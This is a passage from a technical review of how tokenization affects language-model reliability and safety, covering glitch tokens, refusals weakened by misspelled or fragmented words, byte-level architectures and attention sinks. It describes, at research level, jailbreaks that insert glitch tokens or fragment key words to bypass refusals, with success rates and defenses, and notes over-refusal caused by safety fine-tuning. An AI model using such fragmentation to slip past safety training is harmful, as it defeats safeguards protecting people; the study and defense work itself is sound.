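This fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average and reduced the mean failure rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token got worse, because their IDs never change. In the same comparison, GlitchCleaner fixed 70.73%, well below the figure its developers reported, so repair rates from different papers are hard to compare. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of glitch tokens were single bytes or short units that no sequence of normal tokens could replace.

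The repair also supports the explanation of the cause. It changes only how the text is split, so if the model then answers correctly, the fault lies in how it handles the original token. GlitchPatch also fixed 82.24% of the tokens that failed repetition, which suggests that the repair does more than make words easier to spell or count by breaking them into smaller pieces.

### Why they matter for safety

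Ordinary testing rarely exposes these failures. Tang and colleagues found a glitch token in only 1.9% of items in four general benchmarks. Their repair applied to 489 of these cases across the ten models and changed the outcome in seven. Benchmark questions resemble training data, so tokens that are rare in training data are usually rare in benchmarks too. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles glitch tokens.

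Glitch tokens can still occur in product names, databases and code. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and tested the models on three practical tasks: answering a question about a named entity, copying a sentence, and completing code that used the token as an identifier. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens, which is good evidence that glitch tokens make models unreliable.

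The evidence that glitch tokens weaken safety training is thinner. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, following the method of *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests, and to 6.1% after the repair. The wording was identical both times, so the difference came from the token IDs. But the experiment didn't test requests with an ordinary token in the same place, so it doesn't show how much of the 23.4% was due to glitch tokens in particular. Fragmenting a word can also affect refusals, because safety training may never have included fragmented words.

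Glitch tokens could also cause errors in tools that monitor a model's internals. Zhang and colleagues found that glitch tokens in Llama 2 produced unusual attention weights and widely scattered feed-forward activations, with the largest differences from normal tokens in layers 19 to 31 of 32. A linear probe fitted on normal text may be unreliable on such activations, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test a probe that detects harmfulness.

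### What belongs to the tokenizer and what to the recipe

The tokenizer determines which tokens can be glitch tokens. OpenAI's later cl100k_base tokenizer, which GPT-4 uses, splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into several ordinary tokens, so the original finding does not apply to that model. *MUTANT* (2025) suggests that tokenizer design matters even when the text stays the same. It compares two tokenizers fitted on the same corpus, with the same first 90% of their vocabulary. One filled the remaining 10% with more subwords and the other with multi-word units. A small Llama model trained with the multi-word version had far fewer suspicious embeddings, but *MUTANT* identified these from the weights and did not confirm them by prompting.

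How a model is trained determines which of those tokens become glitch tokens. GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 glitch tokens in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX on the Pile, which it had also used to fit the tokenizer, while OLMo's developers trained on a different dataset. Lists of glitch tokens and repairs for them therefore have to be redone for each model. Tang and colleagues have to rebuild their substitution table after any fine-tuning, and rebuilding it takes 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight GPUs.

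The sequence-processing architecture matters much less, because the embedding lookup happens before the first layer. Land and Bartolo also confirmed six glitch tokens in the hybrid model Jamba. Zhang and colleagues' results on attention weights would not apply to a model without attention, but glitch tokens there would have the same cause. A byte-level model has no rare subwords, though it can still have rare bytes.

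Any learned system is unpredictable on inputs that its training barely covered, because the data did little to determine its behavior there. A subword vocabulary makes this problem unusually severe. A model can often handle an unfamiliar sentence because it has learned the individual tokens, but having learned "Nit" and "rome" doesn't help it with the single token "TheNitrome", whose embedding shares no parameters with theirs.

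## Refusals that depend on how text is split into tokens

Glitch tokens cause trouble because they appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. Common, well-trained tokens can also cause trouble when they appear in an unusual sequence.

### One string, many token sequences

A subword vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same text into tokens. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small vocabulary that contains the single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". Its tokenizer turns the word "revolution" into one token, but the sequence "re", "v", "ol", "ution" spells the same word, and so do the ten single letters. Nine sequences spell it in total. One is the whole-word token, and the other eight write each of "re", "ol" and "ution" either as one token or as single letters. The number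 of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Each of these sequences is a tokenization of the word, and the one the tokenizer normally returns is the canonical tokenization. The others are different inputs to the model, and standard training never includes them. Typos have a similar effect, because the tokenizer can't use the whole-word token for a misspelling like "revoluton" and has to split it into pieces.

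Models handle these unfamiliar sequences better than one might expect. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three chat models the questions from 20 benchmarks, split either at random or into single characters. The text itself was unchanged. The models kept the following shares of their normal performance:

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
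| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

In further tests by Zheng and colleagues, the Llama-3.1-8B chat model repeated an oddly split word correctly 92% of the time. But when shown a real misspelling next to a correctly spelled word with an unusual split, it picked out the misspelling only 55.8% of the time, close to chance. It seems to recognize the word but treat it as misspelled. The base model scored about the same on both tests, yet base models wrote garbled text when continuing an oddly split prompt, probably because they imitated the supposed errors. Supervised fine-tuning on conversations removed most of this problem by separating the user's text from the model's reply.

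Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found a similar pattern inside OLMo-2-7B. They compared the activations at a prompt's last token under canonical and alternative splits. In all but the final layer, the difference shrank during pre-training without disappearing. Failures on a coding benchmark dropped sharply at supervised fine-tuning for both kinds of split. These results are mostly for English, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that robustness varies by language.

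Refusals are less robust than these general abilities. Small spelling changes can weaken a chat model's refusal of a harmful request, even when a human reader would still understand the request. In 2025 work cited by Steger and colleagues, Geh and colleagues also weakened refusals by changing only how the text was split into tokens.

### Measuring refusal at the first token

In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) propose that spelling changes can prevent refusals because they break up the words that would normally trigger one, and safety training never taught the models to refuse requests containing the broken-up words. They tested this on five chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They work for Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company with a commercial interest in the subject.

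Their main measure is the gap between the refusal and compliance scores at the first token of the reply:

Gap = max_{r∈R} logit(r) − max_{a∈A} logit(a)

R is a short list of tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and A is a list of tokens that often begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". A positive gap means that the most probable token in R is more probable than the most probable token in A. Because softmax is exponential, a gap of g makes the R token e^g times as probable as the A token.

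The gap is a useful but imperfect predictor of whether the model will refuse. Across four models, a randomly chosen refused request has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one 84% of the time, with individual models ranging from 66% to 98%. Li and colleagues also searched for fragmented versions of requests that would turn the gap negative, and judged 167 of the resulting replies. Only 48% were at least partly harmful. In the rest, the model began its reply differently but still avoided giving harmful help.

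Safety training seems to create most of the gap. On normally spelled harmful requests, the average gap was between +1.6 and +2.6 in three base models and between +9.0 and +15.7 in their chat versions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it rose from 1.6 to 13.6, so the best refusal token went from about five times as probable as the competing token to about 800,000 times as probable.

The comparison shows only where the refusal signal comes from. Li and colleagues also take it as evidence against a rival explanation, that pre-training leaves models with weak representations of rare token sequences, but weak representations of fragmented words could still prevent that signal from appearing. A small comprehension test doesn't settle the question, because the five models identified between 30% and 60% of 20 fragmented words and Li and colleagues computed no baseline.

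### Where the signal appears in the network

To locate the signal, Li and colleagues divided the gap into contributions from each layer. They took the unembedding rows of the best refusal token and the best compliance token, subtracted one from the other to get a direction d, and computed

contribution of layer l = Δh_l · d

where Δh_l is what layer l adds to the stream. This d comes from the output vocabulary, unlike the refusal direction, which researchers compute from average activations. The contributions accounted for 65% to 87% of the gap, and the rest depends on interactions that a simple sum cannot capture. Most layers pushed toward compliance, while a few in roughly the last 30% of the network pushed toward refusal and outweighed them.

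This kind of analysis favors late layers, because they prepare the residual stream for the unembedding matrix. Activation patching gave more mixed results. Li and colleagues patched activations from the normal request into the run on the fragmented one and measured how much of the gap this closed at each layer. The largest single gain was at layer 19 of 36 in Qwen-3-4B, layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 9 of 32 in Mistral. With 20 prompts per model, these estimates have margins of error of about 20 percentage points. The late layers probably write most of the refusal signal, but the disruption may begin well before them.

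In Qwen and Gemma, patching one layer could restore a good part of the gap, while in Llama and Mistral the effect was spread across more layers. Li and colleagues note that either the tokenizer or the training recipe could explain this difference. They group Llama 3.1 with Mistral as users of SentencePiece, a tokenizer library, but Meta had already switched to a tokenizer based on OpenAI's tiktoken in Llama 3, which weakens the case for a tokenizer effect.

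### Looking for the missing examples

To check whether safety training included fragmented requests, Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets for three kinds of deliberately altered spelling and found none. When they tested the scanner on artificial examples, it caught nearly all cases of two kinds, but its success rate on the third fell from 100% for heavy alterations to 30% for light ones.

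The developers of the five models have not published all their safety data, so the public datasets are only a stand-in. The scan also wasn't designed to find ordinary typos, which fragment words too. The scan is evidence that deliberate fragmentation is rare in this kind of data, but it doesn't show that the models never encountered a fragmented harmful request.

A lack of oddly split examples in training would not fully explain the weaker refusals either. Standard training also contains only canonical splits of ordinary questions, yet Zheng and colleagues' models kept most of their ability to answer oddly split ones. Refusal must therefore generalize less well than question answering, possibly because it relies on a narrower set of cues. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests that certain input tokens with an outsized influence on refusals may be lexical shortcuts. In Li and colleagues' own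 experiments, altering one safety-related word weakened refusals more than altering one neutral word in all six models, including one with 72 billion parameters. When a language model judged whether the replies were actually harmful, the difference held in four of the six.

### Retraining on fragmented text

Li and colleagues then added the missing examples. They trained 55 checkpoints, many of them on data in which half of the harmful requests had altered spelling. They compared two training methods and used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

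Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of a given reply, here a refusal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies and minimizes

−log σ(β [log(P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x)) − log(P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x))])

where x is the request, y⁺ the preferred reply, y⁻ the rejected one, P₀ the model before this training and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends on how far the preferred reply gains on the rejected one, and β sets how strongly. Li and colleagues expected this to produce a more selective repair.

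The table compares the two methods under the same settings, with fragmented requests in the training data. "Harmful" is the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack with altered spelling got at least a partly harmful answer. "Refused" is the percentage of harmless requests that the model declined.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, DPO | Harmful, fine-tuning | Refused, before | Refused, DPO | Refused, fine-tuning |
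|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 35.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0 | 18.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 66.8 |

DPO did not reliably fix the problem. It worked best on Mistral, but when Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds and fewer training pairs, the harmful-answer rate ranged from 20% to 37%. More data did not help Llama or Qwen-2.5. The result is less certain for Qwen-3 and Gemma, which had few training pairs.

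Li and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning fixed the weakness in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but only by making the models refuse many harmless requests too. This overstates the result for Mistral. After training, fragmentation could overturn 22% of its refusals, down from 94%, but its rate of harmful answers fell by only 4.5 points. The language models that judged the answers ranked the training methods in much the same order, but their estimates for the same model differed by up to 18 points, so only the improvements in Llama and Gemma are large enough to be convincing.

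The training data may have contributed to the excess refusals. The paper describes fragmenting harmful requests but not harmless ones, so a model could lower its loss by refusing anything with odd spelling. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama refused 67.6% of harmless requests after similar training on normally spelled text alone. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) suggests that training on a fixed refusal has much the same effect as training a model to produce the same sentence whatever the input, which could be another cause. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reduced excess refusals by adding harmless examples that contained the same trigger phrases as the harmful ones. The equivalent here would be to add fragmented harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

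### Does the weakness come from the tokenizer or the data?

The tokenizer may cause this weakness by breaking up important words. If so, the weakness should persist under any training data as long as the tokenizer stays the same. Alternatively, narrow safety data may cause the weakness, and the tokenizer may only determine which spelling changes expose it. In that case, better training should remove the weakness without a new tokenizer.

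*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the tokenizer has an effect of its own. The team trained 14 models with the same architecture, data sources and initialization but different tokenizers, then tested them on typos, unusual formatting and other variations. On average, the models lost between 17% and 27% of their accuracy, depending on the tokenizer. A byte-level model handled some kinds of noise well but still lost accuracy. Increasing model size from 300 million to 7 billion parameters made little difference. All of these were base models, so the results are not direct evidence about refusals.

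Other experiments kept the tokenizer and changed the training. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. Random splits at test time reduced the model's accuracy by 29.8% when it had been trained on canonical splits, but barely changed it when it had been trained on varied splits. *StochasTok* (2025) found that training on varied splits also brings the internal representations of a word's different splits closer together. Training can therefore make a model with a subword tokenizer robust to unusual splits, at least on simple tasks.

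The evidence for refusals is less direct. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same way with and without irrelevant additions to a prompt, which made it less susceptible to them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented preference data in stages and lowered harmful answers to unfamiliar kinds of request by 13.6 points, with refusals of harmless requests near zero. Neither result is about token splits, but both suggest that Li and colleagues' failure with DPO may be specific to their recipe. Refusals can also fail for reasons other than fragmentation. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that they do not always carry over from chat to robot control.

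Li and colleagues' results also show that a subword tokenizer leaves enough information for a model to refuse. When Qwen-3-4B reasoned before answering, its harmful-answer rate fell from 5.5% to 1.5%, and its reasoning often restored the fragmented words. Among models without built-in reasoning, a prompt to analyze the request before answering helped Mistral but not Llama. Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that is also a Llama model with a subword tokenizer, reduced Llama's harmful-answer rate from 37% to 10%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by less than one percentage point.

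The data explanation therefore fits the evidence better, although nobody has yet confirmed it for refusals. Li and colleagues conclude that fragmented training examples are necessary but not sufficient. Their evidence that the examples are not sufficient holds for the recipe they tested, on small models and in English. Calling them necessary is too strong, since reasoning and the classifier both helped without any new training on such examples. A direct test would apply the same safety training to several models that differ only in their tokenizers, then repeat it with broader data. The *TokSuite* models would be a good place to start.

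A new tokenizer would change which spellings break up which words, so lists of weak points would need to be re-estimated. The first-token gap depends more on how the model is trained. In a model that reasons before it answers, the first token usually belongs to the reasoning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI has moved from training models to refuse, as with o3, to training them to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, as with GPT-5 Thinking. Such an answer may start like any other and leave out only the dangerous part. A low gap would then no longer be a sign that safety training had failed.

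## What byte-level models would change

A byte-level model receives the raw bytes of UTF-8, the usual encoding of text on computers, instead of subword tokens. In UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues note in *Bolmo* (2025) that such a model still has a tokenizer in the strict sense, because UTF-8 is one. The typo "revoluton" removes one byte of "revolution" and leaves the other nine unchanged, whereas a subword tokenizer replaces the whole-word token with several others. Byte-level models should avoid glitch tokens almost entirely, but it is less clear that their refusals would survive misspellings.

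### Why bytes need grouping

ByT5, a byte-level transformer published in 2022, ran all its layers on every byte. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reports that ByT5 handled noisy text well and was competitive with subword models on a quarter of the data, but needed far more computation. MambaByte (2024) replaced attention with Mamba layers, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But most of the computation in a large transformer comes from the feed-forward layers, so more efficient attention doesn't solve the problem of running the network several times as often as a subword model does.

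*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) compared subword and byte-level models trained on the same data with about the same computation per byte. A subword transformer averaged 53.3% on seven benchmarks. Two models that processed every byte separately, a Mamba model and a transformer, each averaged about 44%.

Newer designs therefore group bytes into patches and run the largest part of the network once per patch. MegaByte uses fixed-length patches, and SpaceByte starts a new patch after each space or similar character. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) and H-Net instead place patch boundaries based on the text's content.

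### The Byte Latent Transformer

BLT, developed at Meta, first runs a separate byte-level model of about 100 million parameters, which predicts each byte from the bytes before it. It then computes the entropy of each prediction, the same measure of uncertainty that GlitchMiner uses. BLT starts a new patch at any byte whose entropy exceeds a threshold. In an example from Pagnoni and colleagues, the entropy exceeds the threshold at both the "G" and the first "e" of "George R.R. Martin". "G" therefore becomes its own patch, and "e" starts a patch that continues to the end of the name because the remaining letters are easy to predict.

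Three further networks process the text. The local encoder looks up a vector for each byte and adds vectors for the strings of three to eight bytes that end at that byte. There are too many possible strings to give each its own row, so a hash function assigns them to the rows of a fixed-size table, where unrelated strings can share a row. A few transformer layers process the resulting vectors. A cross-attention layer then produces one vector per patch, using a query from the patch and keys and values from its bytes.

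The global transformer takes these patch vectors as input and does most of the computation. It works like an ordinary language model, with patches in place of tokens. The local decoder then reverses the cross-attention, so that each byte draws information from the patch vectors, and uses the result to predict the next byte. During generation, the global transformer runs only when a new patch begins.

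### H-Net

H-Net learns its boundaries together with the rest of its weights. Its encoder, typically four Mamba layers, produces a vector x_t at each byte. H-Net then computes a boundary score from adjacent vectors:

p_t = ½ [1 − cos(W_q x_t, W_k x_{t−1})]

W_q and W_k are learned matrices, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors. If p_t is at least 0.5, a new chunk begins at byte t. For example, a cosine of −0.2 gives a p_t of 0.6, so a new chunk begins. Only the vectors at the start of each chunk go on to the main network, which is usually a transformer.

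The choice between boundary and no boundary is abrupt, which makes it hard to train by gradient descent. H-Net therefore blends the main network's output z_k for chunk k with the outputs for earlier chunks:

s_k = P_k z_k + (1 − P_k) s_{k−1}

P_k is the boundary score at the start of the chunk. If the score is 0.6, s_k is 60% new output and 40% the previous blend. H-Net copies s_k to every byte up to the next boundary and adds a projection of each byte's own encoder vector. A decoder then predicts the next byte.

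Without further constraints, training could make every byte a boundary or almost none. Hwang and colleagues add a loss term to prevent this:

L_ratio = N/(N − 1) · [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)]

Here F is the fraction of bytes that start a chunk, G is the average boundary score, and N is the target number of bytes per chunk. For N = 6, the term equals 6 if F and G are both 1, 1.2 if both are 0, and 1 if both are one sixth.

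The resulting boundaries fall mostly at spaces. The main network can itself be an H-Net, which groups the chunks again. In this two-stage version, the larger chunks often contain phrases such as "the backbone".

### Converting an existing subword model

Developers can also reuse the weights of a subword model. Pagnoni and colleagues initialized BLT's global transformer with Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on 220 billion tokens of text. The resulting model scored 63.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 66.3% for the original Llama and 25.2% for a BLT trained from scratch on the same amount of text. But it scored only 66.6% on an easy set of science questions, compared with 83.4% for the original.

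Bolmo, a conversion of the open model Olmo 3 7B, stays closer to its source. Minixhofer and colleagues first freeze the transformer layers and train new byte-level components to imitate the original model. The boundary predictor learns to reproduce the subword tokenizer's boundaries, with over 99% accuracy. The encoder learns to produce patch vectors that, after four transformer layers, yield nearly the same activations as the original embeddings, and the decoder learns to match the original output probabilities. The researchers then train the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget.

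On multiple-choice science and medicine questions, Bolmo scored 65.5% and Olmo 3 scored 66.3%. In mathematics, Bolmo scored 48.9% and Olmo 3 scored 55.3%. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the loss to continued training in general, because Olmo 3 also got worse when they trained it further on the same data without converting it. *KazByte* (2026), another conversion project, adapts Qwen models to Kazakh with a byte-level adapter.

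### Robustness to noisy text

Pagnoni and colleagues added noise to HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the best of four endings for a short passage. They used five kinds: spaced-out capitals, deleted characters, random upper and lower case, repeated characters, and all capitals. Hwang and colleagues used the same five. Guessing would give 25% accuracy, and the last column of the table shows how much of each model's accuracy above that level remained under noise.

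| Model | Clean | Noisy, average | Spaced-out capitals | Advantage over guessing kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Subword baseline for BLT, 8B | 79.1 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 80.7 | 64.3 | 61.3 | 71% |
| BLT, 8B | 80.6 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 72% |
| Subword baseline for H-Net, 1.3B | 58.0 | 32.3 | 31.6 | 22% |
| H-Net, two stages, 1.6B | 62.2 | 40.9 | 31.1 | 43% |

BLT's average here is the mean of its five noisy scores. Pagnoni and colleagues' own table gives 64.3, which doesn't match those scores.

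Both byte-level models clearly outperformed subword models trained on the same data. But Llama 3.1, a subword model trained on about 16 times as much text as BLT, was almost as robust, so more or better data can make up for most of the tokenizer's disadvantage. A version of H-Net with boundaries at spaces averaged 39.8%, so the learned boundaries contributed little. On spaced-out capitals, H-Net did no better than its subword baseline.

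*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports a smaller difference for another byte-level design. Its model averaged 29.00% across clean and noisy HellaSwag, compared with 27.73% for a transformer. Both scores are so close to guessing that they are weak evidence about robustness.

Spelling tests show a similar mix of causes. On CUTE, a benchmark of tasks such as spelling words and swapping letters, Bolmo scored 78.6% and the original Olmo 3, a subword model, scored 56.9%. After further training on Bolmo's data, which included spelling exercises, Olmo 3 reached 72.9%, so most of the improvement came from the data.

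### The cost in compute

Grouping bytes into patches removes most of the extra computation that byte-level models need. BLT matched the average benchmark performance of a subword baseline trained with the same computation. Pagnoni and colleagues estimate that patches averaging eight bytes would save nearly half the computation when the model is in use. The two-stage H-Net averaged 58.2% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a subword baseline that used the same computation per byte.

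Byte-level models can run slower than ordinary transformers that use the same amount of computation, because current software and hardware suit ordinary transformers better. Bolmo generated about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for Olmo 3, when both grouped text into units of the same average length. Bolmo became faster than Olmo 3 only when its units averaged about 6.6 bytes. These measurements are for one request at a time, and Minixhofer and colleagues note that serving many requests together needs further work. They also note that all leading language models still used subword tokenizers in late 2025.

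### Which tokenizer problems would remain

A byte-level model has no vocabulary entries for rare usernames or fragments such as "rastructure", so the usual cause of glitch tokens disappears. It can still have untrained bytes, because valid UTF-8 never contains 13 of the 256 byte values (C0, C1 and F5 to FF in hexadecimal). If a model trains only on valid text and its developers don't use these bytes as special markers, the input vectors for these bytes receive no useful training. Ordinary messages can't contain them, but a program could pass them to the model in raw files. Software can reject them, since the list is short and known in advance.

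A byte-level model converted from a subword model may keep more of the problem with untrained tokens. Bolmo retains the subword embedding table and adds to each byte's vector the embedding of the longest vocabulary entry that ends at that byte. If the text contains an untrained token's string, Bolmo can still retrieve that token's untrained vector. The first stage of conversion also trains Bolmo to imitate the original model, including its faults. The risk is inferred from the design and has not been measured. Minixhofer and colleagues report that a larger encoder could replace the subword embeddings, which would remove the untrained vectors.

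Alternative tokenizations disappear too, because each string of characters has only one UTF-8 encoding. Text that looks identical can still differ in its bytes. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a combining accent. Software can convert both to the same form before the model receives them.

Patch boundaries are a new source of variation. Common subword tokenizers first split text into words or similar units, so a typo usually affects only the tokens near it. In BLT, the small model's predictions depend on up to 512 preceding bytes, so a typo can also shift boundaries in later words. Pagnoni and colleagues found that patches grew longer in repetitive text, because repeated passages are easy to predict. For their largest entropy-based model, they reduced this effect by restarting the small model's context at each new line and setting boundaries based on increases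 in entropy.

Shifted boundaries don't necessarily cause errors. Pagnoni and colleagues lowered BLT's entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 after training, which produced more patches and improved its benchmark results. Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces from an example text and found that H-Net often still placed boundaries between words. Both results suggest some tolerance, but neither experiment tested whether an edit chosen to shift boundaries could change a refusal.

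Byte-level models can also avoid a problem with unfinished words. A subword tokenizer uses later characters to decide where a token ends, so a prompt that stops mid-word may end in an unusual token. BLT and H-Net place each boundary without using later text, but Bolmo's boundary predictor looks one byte ahead, which helps it separate "flower" from "bed" in "flowerbed".

The first-token gap that Li and colleagues used to measure refusal would need a new definition. "Sorry" and "Sure" start with the same byte, so the first byte can't distinguish them. Researchers could compare whole words instead, multiplying the probabilities of their successive bytes.

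### A byte-level model with clean safety data

Suppose developers train a byte-level model to refuse harmful requests, but every request in the safety data has normal spelling. A user then sends a harmful request with one letter changed in its most important word.

Changing one byte changes more of the model's input than that byte, but not the whole sequence. In BLT, the changed byte belongs to strings of three to eight bytes that end at its position or up to seven positions later. If the text continues that far, 33 of the 48 string lookups at these eight positions change. The patch boundaries may also shift, so the global transformer receives different vectors.

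Pre-training may have taught the model to recover the intended word from an altered spelling, because doing so helps it predict the text that follows. If the altered and normal requests produce similar activations by the time the model begins to form a refusal, the refusal should carry over. But safety training never tested whether it does, so it could have taught the model to rely on cues that occur only in normally spelled requests, and the training loss would be just as low.

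The byte-level model would therefore probably keep some weakness to unusual spelling, especially when the changes are extensive. Spaced-out letters are a likely example, since H-Net had no advantage on them even in an ordinary benchmark. The model would also keep weaknesses that have little to do with spelling, such as failures to refuse reworded requests or requests in languages missing from the safety data. It would no longer be vulnerable to attacks that change the token IDs but not the text.

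A model that recognizes a misspelled or otherwise noisy harmful request more reliably has a better chance of refusing it, but if it fails to refuse, it may also give a more useful answer. Li and colleagues suggest that tokenizer-free designs would reduce the weakness they studied, although they tested only subword models.

### The missing refusal tests

A search of the preprint literature found no direct test of refusals or jailbreak resistance in a byte-level model, and no test of whether a converted model keeps its refusals.

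Bolmo and the further-trained version of Olmo 3 would be a good pair for such an experiment, because their transformer layers received the same number of updates on the same data. Researchers could give both models the same safety training, once with only normally spelled requests and once with misspelled harmful and harmless requests added. They would then measure how often each model answers harmful requests, both normally spelled and misspelled, and how often it refuses misspelled harmless ones. They would also ask ordinary questions with the same misspellings to learn whether a model had failed to understand a request or had understood it and failed to refuse.

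If the tokenizer is the cause, misspellings should increase harmful answers much less in the byte-level model than in the subword model when both are trained on clean safety data. If the narrow data is the cause, the increase should be about the same in both. Bolmo imitates subword boundaries and retains subword embeddings, so it could understate the benefit of removing the tokenizer. The experiment should also include a byte-level model and a subword model trained from scratch on the same data.

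To test whether refusals survive conversion, researchers could use a method that Minixhofer and colleagues applied to instruction following. They took a version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions, subtracted the base model's weights, and added the difference to Bolmo's transformer layers:

W_new = W_Bolmo + (W_trained − W_base)

Without further training, this raised Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the instruction-trained Olmo 3. Refusals might transfer the same way, but the method leaves Bolmo's byte encoder and decoder unchanged, and Minixhofer and colleagues found that it doesn't work for every model. To test this directly, researchers could repeat the procedure with a safety-trained version of Olmo 3, then give the original and the converted model the same harmful and harmless requests, with both normal and altered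 spelling.

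## Attention sinks and massive activations

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention from other tokens regardless of its meaning. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 15-billion-parameter transformer in which the first token received 46.7% of attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. Sinks often occur with massive activations, which are extreme values in a few channels of the residual stream at a few tokens. A new tokenizer would probably not remove either, because both result from how attention and normalization work.

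### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

Softmax weights add up to one, so a head always adds some average of the value vectors to the residual stream. Many heads do a narrow job and have nothing to retrieve most of the time. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites two examples from earlier work. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2 7B is active on code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text.

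Suppose a head attends to apostrophes and the text has five tokens, whose values are, for simplicity, single numbers: 0, 3, −1, 2 and 4. If there is no apostrophe and all five scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 0.2, and the head adds 1.6 to the residual stream even though it found nothing. If the first token has a score of 8 instead, its weight is e^8 / (e^8 + 4), or 0.9987, and the head adds only 0.003, so it is in effect off. If one of the other tokens is an apostrophe with a score of 12, that token gets a weight of 0.98 and the head is on again.

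A good sink has a key that matches almost every query and a value close to zero. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. But the sink needs a higher score as the text gets longer. To hold 99% of the weight against n − 1 other tokens with scores of 0, it needs a score of ln(99(n − 1)), which is 6.0 for a text of five tokens, 11.5 for a thousand and 18.4 for a million.

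*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 200 studies and reports attention sinks in many kinds of transformer. In BERT, an older language model, the sinks are often markers that separate sentences, and in image models they are often patches of background. Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it both receives a lot of attention and carries little information.

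Sun and colleagues measure how common sinks are with a sink ratio. For each head, they compute the average attention that token k receives in a text of T tokens:

α_k = (1/T) Σ_t A_tk

The paper uses 64-token texts and counts a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of the text has an α_k above 0.3. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token an α_k of about 0.07. The sink ratio is the share of heads with a sink.

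### A proof for one class of tasks

Ran-Milo proves that softmax attention needs a sink for one artificial task. Each text starts with a token that has no content. Every other token has a content vector with random entries from a continuous distribution of bounded density, and one of these tokens, at a random position j, is the trigger. Markers identify the first token, the trigger and the ordinary tokens. The model must output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where it must output the average of all the tokens so far, leaving out the first:

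y_j = (1/(j − 1)) Σ_{k=2}^{j} x_k

The theorem covers models with a single softmax attention layer, texts of at least four tokens, and vectors with at least five entries. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every model whose worst-case error is at most η gives the first token an attention weight of at least 1 − ε at every non-trigger position, with probability at least 1 − δ.

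The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a fixed amount of attention weight falls on content tokens at a position where the output must be zero. The model's value matrix must then map their content to almost zero. But the same matrix must preserve that content at the trigger. Two texts that differ in only one content entry would therefore produce almost the same output at the trigger, even though their correct averages differ.

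Unlike softmax attention, ReLU attention can give every token zero weight, because it sets negative scores to zero and divides by the number of tokens instead of the sum of the weights. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU model that solves the task exactly and never attends to the first token at a non-trigger position. In experiments on 16-token texts, softmax models developed strong sinks after training, but ReLU models did not.

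The result is weaker for models with several layers, guaranteeing only that some layer has a sink at some non-trigger position when the trigger is the third token or later. In one trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head had no sink while others had strong ones.

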